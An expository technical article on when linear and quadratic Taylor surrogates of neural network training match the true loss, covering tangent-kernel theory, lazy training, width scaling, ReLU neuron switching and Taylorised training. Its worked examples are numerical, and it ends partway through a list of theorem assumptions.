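# Quadratic approximations of neural network training: when they match the true loss and how the error is bounded

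## The network, its training loss and the kinds of Taylor model

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. It takes an input x, such as an image or a passage of text, and returns an output f(w; x) that depends on the weights w as well. Training means choosing the weights so that the outputs fit a set of examples. A loss function ℓ measures how far one output lies from its target, and the training loss L(w) is the average of ℓ over all n examples. Most training methods are variants of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction in which the loss falls fastest:

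w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the vector of first derivatives of the loss, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step.

The loss is usually a simple function of the network's outputs. For example, the squared loss ½(f − y)², for a target y, is convex in the output f, so any local minimum is also global. But the outputs are a complicated function of the weights, and the training loss is generally not convex in the weights. This makes it hard to derive where gradient descent will end up. One way around this is to replace the network or its loss with a surrogate, a low-degree polynomial that approximates it near a chosen setting of the weights. Much of the theory of very wide networks relies on linear surrogates. Quadratic surrogates add a second-order term, which captures some of the curvature that linear ones lose.

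### A two-layer network and its expansion

Many of the theorems concern a small architecture, which Bai and Lee (2020), in *Beyond Linearization*, write as

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with r running from 1 to m.

Each term is a neuron. The number of neurons m is the width, w_r is the vector of weights connecting the input to neuron r, σ is a fixed non-linear function (the activation), and a_r is a sign, +1 or −1. Bai and Lee hold the signs fixed and train only the w_r. They draw the starting weights w_{0,r} from a Gaussian distribution, scaled so that w_{0,r}·x is typically of size one. A sum of m such terms with random signs is roughly √m in size, so the factor 1/√m keeps the output at roughly size one whatever the width. Bai and Lee also pair each neuron of sign +1 with one of sign −1 that has the same starting weights, so the untrained network's output is exactly zero.

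Write Δ_r = w_r − w_{0,r} for the change in a neuron's weights. Taylor's theorem, which approximates a smooth function near a point by a polynomial built from its derivatives there, gives

f(x) = f_0(x) + f^L(x) + f^Q(x) + remainder

f^L(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ′(w_{0,r}·x) (Δ_r·x)

f^Q(x) = (1/(2√m)) Σ_r a_r σ″(w_{0,r}·x) (Δ_r·x)²

where f_0 is the untrained network. "Linear" and "quadratic" refer here to the weight change only. The input still passes through σ′ and σ″, so f^L can be a very non-linear function of x.

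Suppose σ″ is Lipschitz with constant C, meaning that it changes by at most C times the change in its argument. Then each neuron's cubic and higher terms total at most C|Δ_r·x|³/6, and the expansion's total error is at most (C/(6√m)) Σ_r |Δ_r·x|³. Bai and Lee assume this smoothness condition, which allows the cubed rectifier max(t, 0)³ but excludes ReLU, max(t, 0), because its slope jumps at zero. The bound is small when training spreads the change thinly over many neurons, which is why width matters.

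The same reasoning covers any smooth function g of the weights. The matrix of its second derivatives is its Hessian, and the eigenvalues of that matrix measure how sharply g curves in different directions. If the Hessian changes by at most M‖Δ‖ when the weights move by Δ, the standard bounds, which Fang, Marumo and Takeda (2026), in *Parameter-Free Cubic-Regularized Newton Method*, recover as a special case, are these:

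- The second-order expansion of g misses its value by at most (M/6)‖Δ‖³.
- The gradient of the expansion misses the true gradient by at most (M/2)‖Δ‖².
- The Hessian itself has moved by at most M‖Δ‖.

Each derivative taken lowers the power of the distance in the error bound by one. A first-order expansion has a value error of at most (B/2)‖Δ‖², where B bounds the size of the Hessian along the segment from the expansion point. Some quite simple functions have no single constant M that holds everywhere. Fang and colleagues relax this condition by letting the third derivative grow with the gradient, ‖∇³g‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇g‖. Their bounds need only the gradient and Hessian at the expansion point, but include a factor that grows exponentially with the distance.

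### Three surrogates on one example

The surrogates differ even for a network with a single weight. Suppose the output is f(w) = e^w, the target is 2, and the loss is L(w) = ½(e^w − 2)². The true loss reaches its minimum of zero at w = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. At the starting point, w = 0, the output and its first and second derivatives all equal 1.

The linearised model expands the outputs to first order around the starting weights w₀ and applies the original loss on top:

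f_lin(w) = f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀)·(w − w₀)

In the example f_lin is 1 + w, so the surrogate loss is ½(w − 1)², which is smallest at w = 1. At that weight the true network outputs 2.718 and its loss is 0.258. The advantage of the linearised model is that its loss is convex in the weights, because it applies a convex loss to a linear function of them.

The quadratic model keeps the next term, again with the original loss on top. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic Models for Understanding Catapult Dynamics of Neural Networks*, define it as

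f_quad(w) = f_lin(w) + ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ H_f(w₀) (w − w₀)

where H_f is the Hessian of the output. In the example f_quad is 1 + w + w²/2, which equals 2 at w = −1 + √3 = 0.732. That is much nearer to 0.693, and the true loss there is only 0.003. The true output at 0.732 exceeds the surrogate's by 0.079. The relaxed bound of Fang and colleagues, which applies with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 1 because every derivative of e^w is e^w, allows an error of 0.116.

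But the parabola also equals 2 at w = −1 − √3 = −2.732. The surrogate loss is zero there too, while the true output is 0.065 and the true loss is about 1.87. Between the two minima, at w = −1, the quadratic model has another stationary point (a point of zero gradient), with a surrogate loss of 1.125. The true loss has no stationary point at either −1 or −2.732. The quadratic term also makes the output less accurate at −2.732, where the linearised output is off by 1.80 and the quadratic one by 1.93. In *Taylorized Training*, Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020) train output expansions of order one to four. They note that a higher order guarantees a better fit only locally, and that from second order on the training problem is no longer convex.

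The local quadratic model of the loss expands L directly around the current weights, rather than expanding the network's outputs. In the example, L(0) = ½, the first derivative is −1 and the second derivative is zero, so the second-order Taylor model is the line ½ − w. This line has no minimum, and at w = 1 its value is −½, which is impossible for a squared loss because it is never negative.

| Loss | Formula in the example | Minimum at w = | True loss there |
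|---|---|---|---|
| True loss | ½(e^w − 2)² | 0.693 | 0 |
| Linearised model | ½(w − 1)² | 1 | 0.258 |
| Quadratic model | ½(w + w²/2 − 1)² | 0.732 and −2.732 | 0.003 and 1.87 |
| Second-order Taylor model of the loss | ½ − w | none | – |

Papers use the word "quadratic" for different things. Zhu and colleagues apply it to the network's outputs, as above. Bai and Lee found a way to suppress the linear term f^L, so they compare their network with the quadratic term f^Q alone. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a quadratic approximation of the loss.

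### Where the loss gets its curvature

Differentiating the squared loss twice shows why the last surrogate in the table behaves so differently from the linearised model. With f_i and y_i for the output and target on example i, the Hessian of the loss is

∇²L = (1/n) Σ_i [ ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ + (f_i − y_i) H_{f,i} ]

The part of the loss's Hessian built from first derivatives, G = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The other part multiplies each residual f_i − y_i by the Hessian of f_i. In the example, G is initially 1, the residual is −1 and the output's second derivative is 1, so the two parts cancel. They stop cancelling as training proceeds. At w = ln 2 the residual is zero, so the loss's second derivative equals G, which is 4.

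For losses other than squared loss, G is (1/n) Σ_i J_iᵀ ℓ″_i J_i, where J_i holds the first derivatives of the outputs on example i and ℓ″_i is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. If ℓ is convex in the outputs, G has no negative eigenvalues. The residual term can have eigenvalues of either sign, and *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) calls it the "non-convex contribution".

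Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out that G is exactly the Hessian, at the expansion point, of the loss obtained by replacing the network with its linearised model and keeping the same loss function. Under the squared loss, the linearised model's loss equals the quadratic model built with G. In the example, putting G in place of the full second derivative gives ½ − w + ½w², which is again ½(w − 1)². With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the linearised model's loss is not quadratic in the weights, so expanding it to second order gives a further surrogate. Meterez and colleagues train on both the linearised model's loss and its quadratic expansion.

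They choose G over the full Hessian because, if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the Taylor model of the loss falls without limit along that direction. According to *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), gradient descent on the model then has an expanding direction at every positive learning rate. This happens when the example is expanded at any point to the left of zero. The real loss cannot behave this way for long because, as Martens argues, a loss that is convex in the outputs and bounded below must soon stop curving downwards along any line. A surrogate that uses G has no such directions, but it leaves out the curvature that comes from the network itself. Meterez and colleagues find it accurate for stretches of up to a tenth of a training run, mostly late in training.

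In the two-layer network above, with a piecewise linear activation such as ReLU, the loss Hessian equals G wherever it exists if only the w_r are trained, because the activation's second derivative is zero away from its kink. The equality fails once the output weights a_r are trained too, because the output then contains products of weights from different layers. Martens is therefore wrong to state it for piecewise linear activations in general. The quadratic model that Zhu and colleagues derive for a two-layer ReLU network contains such a product, the change in a_r times the change in w_r, which would vanish if Martens' statement were true in general.

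The first derivatives of the outputs enter a second matrix, the tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced to describe training in terms of the outputs. Its entry for two inputs x and z is

K(x, z) = ∇f(w; x)·∇f(w; z)

The tangent kernel K measures how much a small gradient step on one input changes the output on another. For n training inputs, K is an n × n matrix, and under the squared loss its non-zero eigenvalues are n times those of the Gauss–Newton matrix G. When f is linear in the weights, K never changes, and each step of gradient descent multiplies the vector of residuals by the same matrix, I − (η/n)K. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) show in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that K is constant only if f is linear in the weights. They also show that if the output Hessian has norm below ε throughout a ball of radius R around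 the starting weights, K changes by at most order εR in that ball.

The Hessian in that bound is the Hessian of the network's output. The loss Hessian can be zero when the output Hessian is not, as the example shows at w = 0. In that example, K = e^{2w}, which rises from 1 at the start to 4 at the true minimum. In the linearised model, K stays at 1. In the quadratic model, K = (1 + w)², which reaches 3 at that model's minimum, w = 0.732.

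### Three senses of "approximates"

A surrogate may be close to the true loss in value over a region, meaning that the two differ by at most a stated amount for every setting of the weights within some distance of the start. Remainder bounds establish this kind of closeness directly. Liu and colleagues, for instance, work in a ball whose radius stays fixed as the width grows. How much an error in the outputs changes the loss depends on ℓ. Bai and Lee assume a loss that changes by no more than its input does, so an output error of e changes the loss by at most e. Under the squared loss, an error of e on top of a residual of r changes the loss by re + ½e², which is how an error of 1.93 at the false minimum becomes a loss of 1.87.

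Gradient descent can follow different paths on two losses that are close in value, because their slopes can differ. Adding 0.01·sin(1000w) to a loss changes its values by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10. A surrogate can therefore also be judged by whether gradient descent on it stays close to gradient descent on the true loss when both start from the same weights. The two paths always stay close at first. In the example, two steps with a learning rate of 0.1 take the true weight to 0.199, compared with 0.190 for the linearised model, 0.198 for the quadratic model and 0.200 for the Taylor model of the loss. The Taylor model of the loss is the second most accurate at this stage, but its weight later diverges to infinity. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use "lazy training" only for cases in which the path of the linearised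 model stays close until training stops. Proving this requires keeping small errors from compounding, and for a general loss the constants in the paper's bound grow exponentially with training time. Agreement also depends on whether one compares weights or outputs, since the linearised model and the true network in the example both end with an output of 2 but with weights 0.307 apart.

The remaining sense compares losses only at points where training could come to rest, whatever path it took. A zero gradient is too weak a test for such points, since maxima and saddle points also have one. A second-order stationary point must have both a zero gradient and a Hessian with no negative eigenvalue. For the quadratic model in the example, w = −1 fails this test because the second derivative of the surrogate loss there is −1.5. Both of the model's minima pass, including the false one, so a low surrogate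 loss at a second-order stationary point does not guarantee a low true loss at the same weights. Bai and Lee's central theorem instead starts from a second-order stationary point of a modified network loss and shows that the loss there is not much higher than the lowest loss a quadratic surrogate can reach. The two sets of weights need not be close.

Real algorithms find second-order stationary points only approximately, so Fang and colleagues use the usual relaxation, which requires a gradient of norm at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue below −δ. In the example, the true loss has a single exact second-order stationary point, at w = ln 2. But w = −5 also qualifies when ε = δ = 0.02, because the gradient and second derivative there are both about −0.013, even though the loss is 1.99. Since a nearly flat region far from the initial weights can meet the relaxed definition, a theorem about approximate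 stationary points has to keep the weights within a bounded region or add a penalty that pulls them back.

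## Why a wide network is close to linear in its weights

The linearised model did poorly on the one-weight example because the second derivative of e^w is as large as the first. In a wide network, the output's second derivatives are much smaller than its first derivatives. We can see why in a network with a single hidden layer.

### One hidden layer

Take the two-layer network f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x) with fixed signs a_r and standard Gaussian starting weights. Let the activation be smooth, like tanh, with a second derivative that never exceeds β in size. Liu and colleagues work through the case of a one-dimensional input, and the calculation for longer inputs is the same. The first derivatives with respect to the weights of neuron r are

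∇_r f = (1/√m) a_r σ′(w_r·x) x

and the second derivatives are

∇_r∇_r f = (1/√m) a_r σ″(w_r·x) x xᵀ, with ∇_r∇_s f = 0 for r ≠ s.

The mixed derivatives vanish because no term of the sum contains the weights of two neurons. The output Hessian H_f therefore consists of m separate blocks along its diagonal. When the input is one-dimensional, each block is a single number and the matrix is diagonal. The norm of such a matrix is the norm of its largest block:

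‖H_f‖ = (1/√m) max_r |σ″(w_r·x)| ‖x‖² ≤ β‖x‖²/√m

The gradient, by contrast, collects a contribution from every neuron:

‖∇f‖² = (‖x‖²/m) Σ_r σ′(w_r·x)²

This is ‖x‖² times an average over the neurons, and the average settles at a fixed positive number as m grows. So the gradient keeps its size while the Hessian shrinks as 1/√m. By Taylor's theorem, the linearised model then has an error of at most

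|f(w) − f_lin(w)| ≤ ½ max‖H_f‖ R² ≤ β‖x‖²R²/(2√m)

anywhere within a distance R of the starting weights. With m = 10,000 and β, ‖x‖ and R all equal to 1, the bound is 0.005. Over the same distance the linear term can change the output by an amount of order one, so the error is about half a percent of the change.

The gradient and Hessian norms scale differently with width because they depend in different ways on the output's sensitivity to each neuron. The derivative of f with respect to the value of neuron r is a_r/√m. For m = 10,000, each of these derivatives is 0.01 or −0.01. The vector they form has Euclidean length 1, because 10,000 squares of 0.01 add up to 1. The Hessian norm scales with the largest entry in absolute value, because each neuron's curvature acts only on its own weights and the curvatures do not add up. The gradient norm scales with the Euclidean length. Widening the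 network makes the entries smaller but leaves the length unchanged, so the Hessian norm shrinks and the gradient norm does not. Liu and colleagues call this result the transition to linearity and extend it to deep networks, with extra logarithmic factors.

The radius R cannot shrink as the network widens. Liu and colleagues note that changing the output on an input from f(w₀) to its target y requires moving the weights a Euclidean distance of at least |f(w₀) − y| divided by the largest gradient norm. This distance is of order one at any width, though each weight changes by only about 1/√m.

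### From a ball of weights to a whole training run

The bound above holds for all weights in a ball, but it does not show that gradient descent stays in the ball, or that its path there matches the path on the linearised model. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved both for the squared loss, under these assumptions:

- The hidden layers all have width m, or their widths grow in fixed proportion.
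- The training inputs are distinct and lie in a bounded set, and the tangent kernel in the limit of infinite width has a smallest eigenvalue λ_min above zero.
- The activation has a bounded derivative, and that derivative is Lipschitz.
- Training uses gradient descent on all the examples at once, with a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), or gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps.

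The threshold applies to a loss summed over the examples and a network with explicit factors of 1/√m, like the one above. Under these assumptions, with probability arbitrarily close to one, the outputs of the network and its linearised model differ by O(1/√m) throughout training, on any input of norm at most one. The tangent kernel also changes by only O(1/√m), and the distance the weights travel stays bounded as m grows.

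The proof relies on three conditions that depend on one another. The weights stay near their starting point if the residuals shrink quickly, the residuals shrink quickly if the kernel stays near its initial value, and the kernel stays near its initial value if the weights stay near their starting point. Lee and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by using induction over the training steps. As long as the weights have stayed close, each step multiplies the bound on the residuals by 1 − ηλ_min/3, so the step lengths are bounded by a geometric series with a finite sum. In a wide enough network, the kernel barely changes over that total distance, so the next step shrinks the residuals too.

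A second argument compares the two runs. Let r be the vector of residuals of the network and r_lin that of the linearised model. In gradient flow with a learning rate of one,

(r_lin − r)′ = −K₀(r_lin − r) + (K_t − K₀) r

where K₀ and K_t are the tangent kernels at the start and at time t. The first term on the right pulls the gap back towards zero. The second term feeds it, but K_t − K₀ has size of order 1/√m and r decays exponentially, so the total over an endless run is still of order 1/√m. Both arguments rely on λ_min. If it is small, the residuals decay slowly, which lets the kernel move further and gives its movement longer to act.

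Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the kernel fell roughly as 1/m, faster than the theorem's bound of 1/√m. The signs a_r may explain this, at least for one hidden layer and a smooth activation. To first order, K(x, x) changes by (2‖x‖²/m) Σ_r σ′(w_r·x) σ″(w_r·x) (Δ_r·x), where Δ_r is the neuron's weight change. Gradient descent gives each Δ_r·x a size of about 1/√m and a sign that depends on a_r, so the m terms largely cancel. A finite network's initial kernel differs from its infinite-width limit by about 1/√m, which is more than the kernel changes in training. Accordingly, Lee and colleagues got better predictions from the actual network's initial kernel than from the limiting one.

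### The lazy-training criterion

Chizat and colleagues derived a test that applies to any smooth model, whether or not it is a neural network. Consider one small gradient step with learning rate η. The loss falls by a fraction of about η‖∇L‖²/L. The first derivatives of the outputs, Df, change by a fraction of at most η‖∇L‖·‖D²f‖/‖Df‖, where D²f holds the second derivatives. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially while Df hardly changes, so the first fraction should be much larger than the second. For the squared loss, ‖∇L‖ is roughly ‖Df‖·‖f − y‖, and the condition becomes

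κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖² ≪ 1

with f and y now standing for the outputs and targets on all training examples together.

For the one-weight example of the previous section, κ = |1 − 2|·1/1² = 1, so we would expect the linearised model to end far from the true minimum, as it did. For the two-layer network with m = 10,000 and all other constants equal to one, κ is 0.01.

Chizat and colleagues point out that the criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so training can be lazy even when κ is large. For the squared loss, they also use κ to bound the gap between the outputs of the two models. After a training time equivalent to k gradient steps of a standard size, the gap is at most about k²κ times the size of the initial residual. (The exact statement replaces the derivatives with Lipschitz constants near the starting point.) Unlike the theorem of Lee and colleagues, this bound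 does not require λ_min to be positive, but it grows with training time. At κ = 0.01, it reaches the size of the initial residual after ten such steps.

### What the output scale does

Chizat and colleagues replace the factor 1/√m in front of the network with a general factor α(m). They show that, if the neurons' initial contributions average to zero, the expected value of κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). With α = 1/√m, this bound goes to zero as the network widens. With α = 1/m, the second term equals one at every width, so the bound does not go to zero. The table gives the orders of magnitude for a smooth activation and a target of order one.

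| | Output scale 1/√m | Output scale 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| Initial output | 1 | 1/√m |
| Gradient norm | 1 | 1/√m |
| Output Hessian norm | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Distance needed to change the output by 1 | 1 | √m |
| Movement of each neuron | 1/√m | 1 |
| Bound on the linearisation error over that distance | 1/√m | 1 |
| κ | 1/√m | 1 |

At scale 1/m, each neuron has so little influence on the output that all the neurons' weights must change by an amount of order one to fit the data. The derivatives σ′(w_r·x) then change too, and the linearised model fails. The infinite-width limit still exists. It is called the mean-field limit, and a partial differential equation for the distribution of the neurons' weights describes it.

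Larger starting weights can also make training lazier. If multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the output by λ^q, as in a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, then starting from weights λ times larger has the same effect as multiplying the output scale by λ^q. The initial output must still stay bounded, which Bai and Lee ensure by pairing neurons of opposite sign.

A lazy network is easier to analyse but often learns less. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a network of three neurons on 100-dimensional inputs. With the output scaled by 1/√m, the test error rose as the width m grew. With 1/m, it stayed fairly close to zero. They also widened VGG-11, a standard convolutional network for images, eightfold and multiplied its output by 10⁷ to force lazy training. It classified 61.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 89.7% for the same network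 at its usual scale.

### Small movement, output rescaling or a vanishing Hessian

Researchers disagree about why wide networks are nearly linear in their weights. One common explanation is that individual weights hardly move. Chizat and colleagues attribute the near-linearity mainly to scale rather than to the number of weights. In their account, training becomes lazy for almost any smooth model if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large α. Liu and colleagues reject both explanations. They argue that the weights travel a Euclidean distance of order one, which is not small. They also argue that a standard network's output is not multiplied by a large constant, and that it starts at order one rather than zero. They attribute the near-linearity to the vanishing output Hessian, which is a property of the model and does not depend on the loss or the training algorithm.

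For the network to become linear over the distance that training covers, its Hessian norm has to be small compared with the *squared* gradient norm, which is the size of the tangent kernel. A vanishing Hessian is not sufficient, because at output scale 1/m the Hessian norm falls faster than at scale 1/√m, and its ratio to the gradient norm also goes to zero, but the network does not become linear over that distance. Liu and colleagues compare the Hessian with the squared gradient norm in an appendix on other ways of scaling the weights.

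The linear approximation can also be accurate when the Hessian is large. Suppose g(w) = 100(e^w − 1), training starts from w = 0 and the target is 2. The second derivative at the start is 100, but the linearised solution, w = 0.02, is close to the true one, w = 0.0198, and the model's output there is 2.02. Without the factor of 100, the linearised solution would be w = 2, where the model's output is 6.39. If we measure the weight in smaller units, u = 100w, the model becomes 100(e^{u/100} − 1), with a first derivative of 1 and a second derivative of 0.01 at the start, and the solution is u = 1.98. The Hessian is now small and the weight moves by an amount of order one, although the model is the same and gradient descent follows the same path once the learning rate is adjusted. In both units κ is 0.02.

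So rescaling and a vanishing Hessian are largely the same explanation, since a network with scale 1/√m is √m times a network with scale 1/m. Liu and colleagues write κ for a rescaled model so that the factor 1/α belongs to the distance from the target and the ratio ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖² is unchanged. But if the derivatives are those of the rescaled model itself, this ratio shrinks by a factor of α. Their objection about the initial output is stronger. If the initial output is not close to zero, α multiplies it too, and κ stops shrinking as α grows. Wide networks avoid this because their random signs keep the initial output at order one.

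A more direct test shows that small movement of the individual weights does not by itself explain why a wide network is close to linear. Liu and colleagues trained a network ending in a softmax, a function that turns a vector of outputs into probabilities, and tracked the tangent kernel before and after the softmax. Both kernels came from the same weights, so the weight movement was identical. At large widths, the kernel of the outputs before the softmax barely changed, while the kernel of the probabilities changed substantially.

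### Two wide networks that do not become linear

Calculus explains the softmax result. Let φ be a non-linear function applied to the output f of a wide network. The Hessian of φ(f) is

φ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + φ′(f) H_f

The second term vanishes as the network widens, but the first has norm |φ″(f)|·‖∇f‖², which stays of order one. For a single input, the kernel of φ(f) is φ′(f)² times the kernel of f, so it changes whenever training moves f to a value where φ has a different slope. Liu and colleagues confirmed this on 60 points in three classes, at widths from 30 to a million, with softmax and with swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, on the output.

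Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent on such a network still drives the squared loss to zero at an exponential rate, provided the network is wide enough and the slope of φ is never smaller than some positive number. Convergence requires the kernel to stay away from singular, a weaker condition than staying constant.

In a classifier, one can also avoid the problem by counting the softmax as part of the loss. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, linearise only the outputs before the softmax, the logits, and apply the softmax to the linearised logits. They prove that the error is at most a constant times (log m)^c/√m throughout training, where c depends on the architecture. For the cross-entropy loss this holds if training adds a penalty ½β‖w − w₀‖² that pulls the weights back to their starting point. Without the penalty, it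 holds if the target gives every class a positive probability, as label smoothing does. (In that case the theorem compares the logits after subtracting their mean, which does not affect the probabilities.)

Without either, the result fails. If the target gives probability one to a single class, the network can only match it by sending the logits to infinity, so the weights leave any fixed ball. Lee and colleagues saw this in experiments with cross-entropy, where the linearised model's error became much worse late in training if it had diverged from the network early on.

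A narrow hidden layer between wide ones also prevents linearity. Suppose that one layer of an otherwise wide network has a single neuron with value b, and that the layers after it compute

f = (1/√m) Σ_j u_j σ(v_j b)

with Gaussian weights u_j and v_j. With the activation σ(z) = z²/2, which Liu and colleagues use in their proof, this is ½cb², where c = (1/√m) Σ_j u_j v_j². The coefficient c is random with variance 3 at every width. The output is therefore a curved function of b, and its curvature does not fade as m grows. All m neurons of the next layer respond to the same b, so their second derivatives act on the same weights and add up, instead of occupying separate blocks. Liu and colleagues prove that the norm of the output Hessian stays above a positive constant, with high probability, throughout a ball of any fixed radius. In an experiment with two outer hidden layers of width 10,000,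 they varied the width of the middle layer from 3 to 1,000. The change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the middle layer's width.

### ReLU networks

ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the Hessian argument does not apply to it. With fixed output weights, the second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and random starting weights almost never land on the kink at w_r·x = 0. The quadratic Taylor model is therefore identical to the linearised model, and the same is true at any higher order. (Training the output weights as well would add the product term described earlier.)

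All of the error comes from neurons that switch between active (w_r·x > 0) and inactive during training. A neuron that does not switch contributes no error. For one that does, the true output and its linearisation differ by |w_r·x| at the new weights, which is at most |Δ_r·x|. To switch, a neuron must also have started with |w_{0,r}·x| smaller than |Δ_r·x|. Suppose that x has length one and that no neuron moves further than R/√m. Since w_{0,r}·x is a standard Gaussian variable, about 0.8R√m of the m neurons start close enough to zero to switch. Each contributes at most R/√m, and the factor 1/√m in front of the network applies as well, so

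|f − f_lin| ≤ about 0.8R²/√m

For m = 10,000 and R = 1, at most about 80 neurons can switch and the error is at most 0.008, which is close to the 0.005 for a smooth activation.

For two inputs x and z, the tangent kernel equals x·z times the share of neurons that are active on both. At most 80 neurons can switch on or off for each input, so the kernel can change by at most 0.016. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) also tracks which neurons are active on each input, using a gate that equals 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, to compare a finite network with gradient flow under a fixed kernel.

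For ReLU, unlike for a smooth activation, it matters that each neuron moves only a little. A bound on only the total Euclidean distance the weights move gives a much weaker guarantee. For example, with m = 10,000 and a total distance of 1, the roughly 160 neurons of positive sign that start nearest to zero could each move by 0.08. All of them would switch, and the error would be about 0.09. This worst-case error shrinks only as m^(−1/6). Gradient descent does not concentrate its movement in this way, because the gradient for each neuron is at most of order 1/√m. A proof for ReLU therefore has to track individual neurons as well as the overall distance.

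Lee and colleagues assume that the activation function has a Lipschitz derivative, which excludes ReLU, although most of their experiments use ReLU. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), if a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow on the squared loss is wide enough, one can study how well it generalises through gradient flow with the fixed kernel.

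### How wide is wide enough

Statements such as O(1/√m) leave out the constants, and several recent papers try to supply them or to make the dependence on training time explicit. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, compare the output of a trained two-layer network with that of its linearised model, averaging over all random starting weights. Their measure is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest mean squared difference that one can achieve by pairing draws from the two distributions. With input dimension d and smallest limiting eigenvalue λ, they bound it by

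r·[ a₁ log m/(λ³md) + a₂ d(1 + t⁸)/(λ^r m^{r/4}) ]

where t is the training time, a₁ and a₂ are constants, and r is a number of at least 5 that one can choose. The first term corresponds to a typical error of √(log m/m), which is the familiar 1/√m up to a logarithm. The second comes from rare starting weights for which the kernel may be nearly singular, so that nothing forces the residuals to decay.

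With r = 5, the second term stays below 1/m only up to a time of about m^(1/32), which is very short. A larger r allows times that grow as any power of m, but it also raises 1/λ to a higher power and requires a wider network. Mosig García and colleagues do not know whether the factor t⁸ is necessary. Their proof assumes a bounded, smooth activation, and they conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU.

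The required width grows with training time in Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*. They train a two-layer network with fixed signs and the activation t²/2 on a sequence of k tasks, for T steps each, and bound how much the training loss on earlier tasks rises as the network trains on later ones. The bound contains a term of order (ηTk)²/√m, where m is the width, so it is useful only if m is far larger than (ηTk)⁴.

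*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) contains a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean 4, for a two-layer tanh network with neurons in pairs of opposite sign and both layers trained by gradient flow on the squared loss. If the network is wide enough, the squared residual at time t is at most ‖y‖²e^{−λt/2} with high probability, where λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel. For 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions and a failure probability of 1%, "wide enough" means between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, it means between 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶.

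Most of this width is needed to keep the kernel from drifting during training, which requires a width of order n³‖y‖²/λ⁴ for n examples. In the smaller case λ is about 0.05, so the factor 1/λ⁴ is about 160,000. Getting the initial kernel close to its limit takes far fewer neurons, about 2 × 10⁸ for 16 inputs. Zhu estimates that a sharper form of the concentration inequality used in that step would reduce the width it needs by a factor of 36 to 121, but would not change the drift requirement.

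Zhu also shows that the Taylor bound depends on the norm used to measure distance. If distance is the largest change in any single weight, the norm of the output Hessian grows as √m, because a ball of fixed radius then lets every weight move by the full radius at once. In the Euclidean norm, the linearisation error still falls as 1/√m.

These widths are sufficient, but experiments suggest that much smaller ones can be enough. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of only 2,048 neurons each on 256 images, and its outputs and loss stayed close to those of the linearised model throughout training. They found that the gap between the network and the linearised model shrank as the network widened and grew with the number of training examples.

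## Adding the quadratic term: how closely the Taylor model follows full training

The linearised model improves only slowly as the network widens. Bai and colleagues proposed to "trade expansion order with width" by keeping more terms of the expansion instead of widening the network. Their method, Taylorised training, expands the network's outputs to order k around the starting weights, applies the original loss to the resulting polynomial, and trains it from those weights. Order one gives the linearised model and order two the quadratic model.

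### Counting powers of the width

For the two-layer network with fixed signs a_r and a smooth activation, the term of order j in the expansion is

(1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ^(j)(w_{0,r}·x) (Δ_r·x)^j / j!

where σ^(j) is the j-th derivative of σ. Gradient descent moves each neuron by about 1/√m. Each of the m summands is then at most of order m^(−j/2), and the whole term is at most of order m^((1−j)/2). So the linear term is of order 1, the quadratic term at most of order 1/√m and the cubic term at most of order 1/m. With m = 10,000, and leaving constants aside, these are 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. An expansion that stops at order k has an error of at most order m^(−k/2).

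The estimated size of the quadratic term depends on how far the neurons move. If each moved by m^(−1/4), the term could be of order one. Bai and Lee reach this case by suppressing the linear term.

### A coupling for any order

The count compares the network and its expansion at the same weights. Bai and colleagues prove that the two training runs also stay together, under these assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer with fixed output signs, standard Gaussian starting weights and inputs of length one.
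- The activation has a bounded, Lipschitz first derivative and a Lipschitz k-th derivative. Tanh qualifies for every k, and ReLU does not.
- Training is gradient flow on the squared loss.
- The tangent kernel in the limit of infinite width has a smallest eigenvalue λ above zero on the training inputs.
- Training runs up to some fixed time t₀, and the network is wide enough for that t₀.

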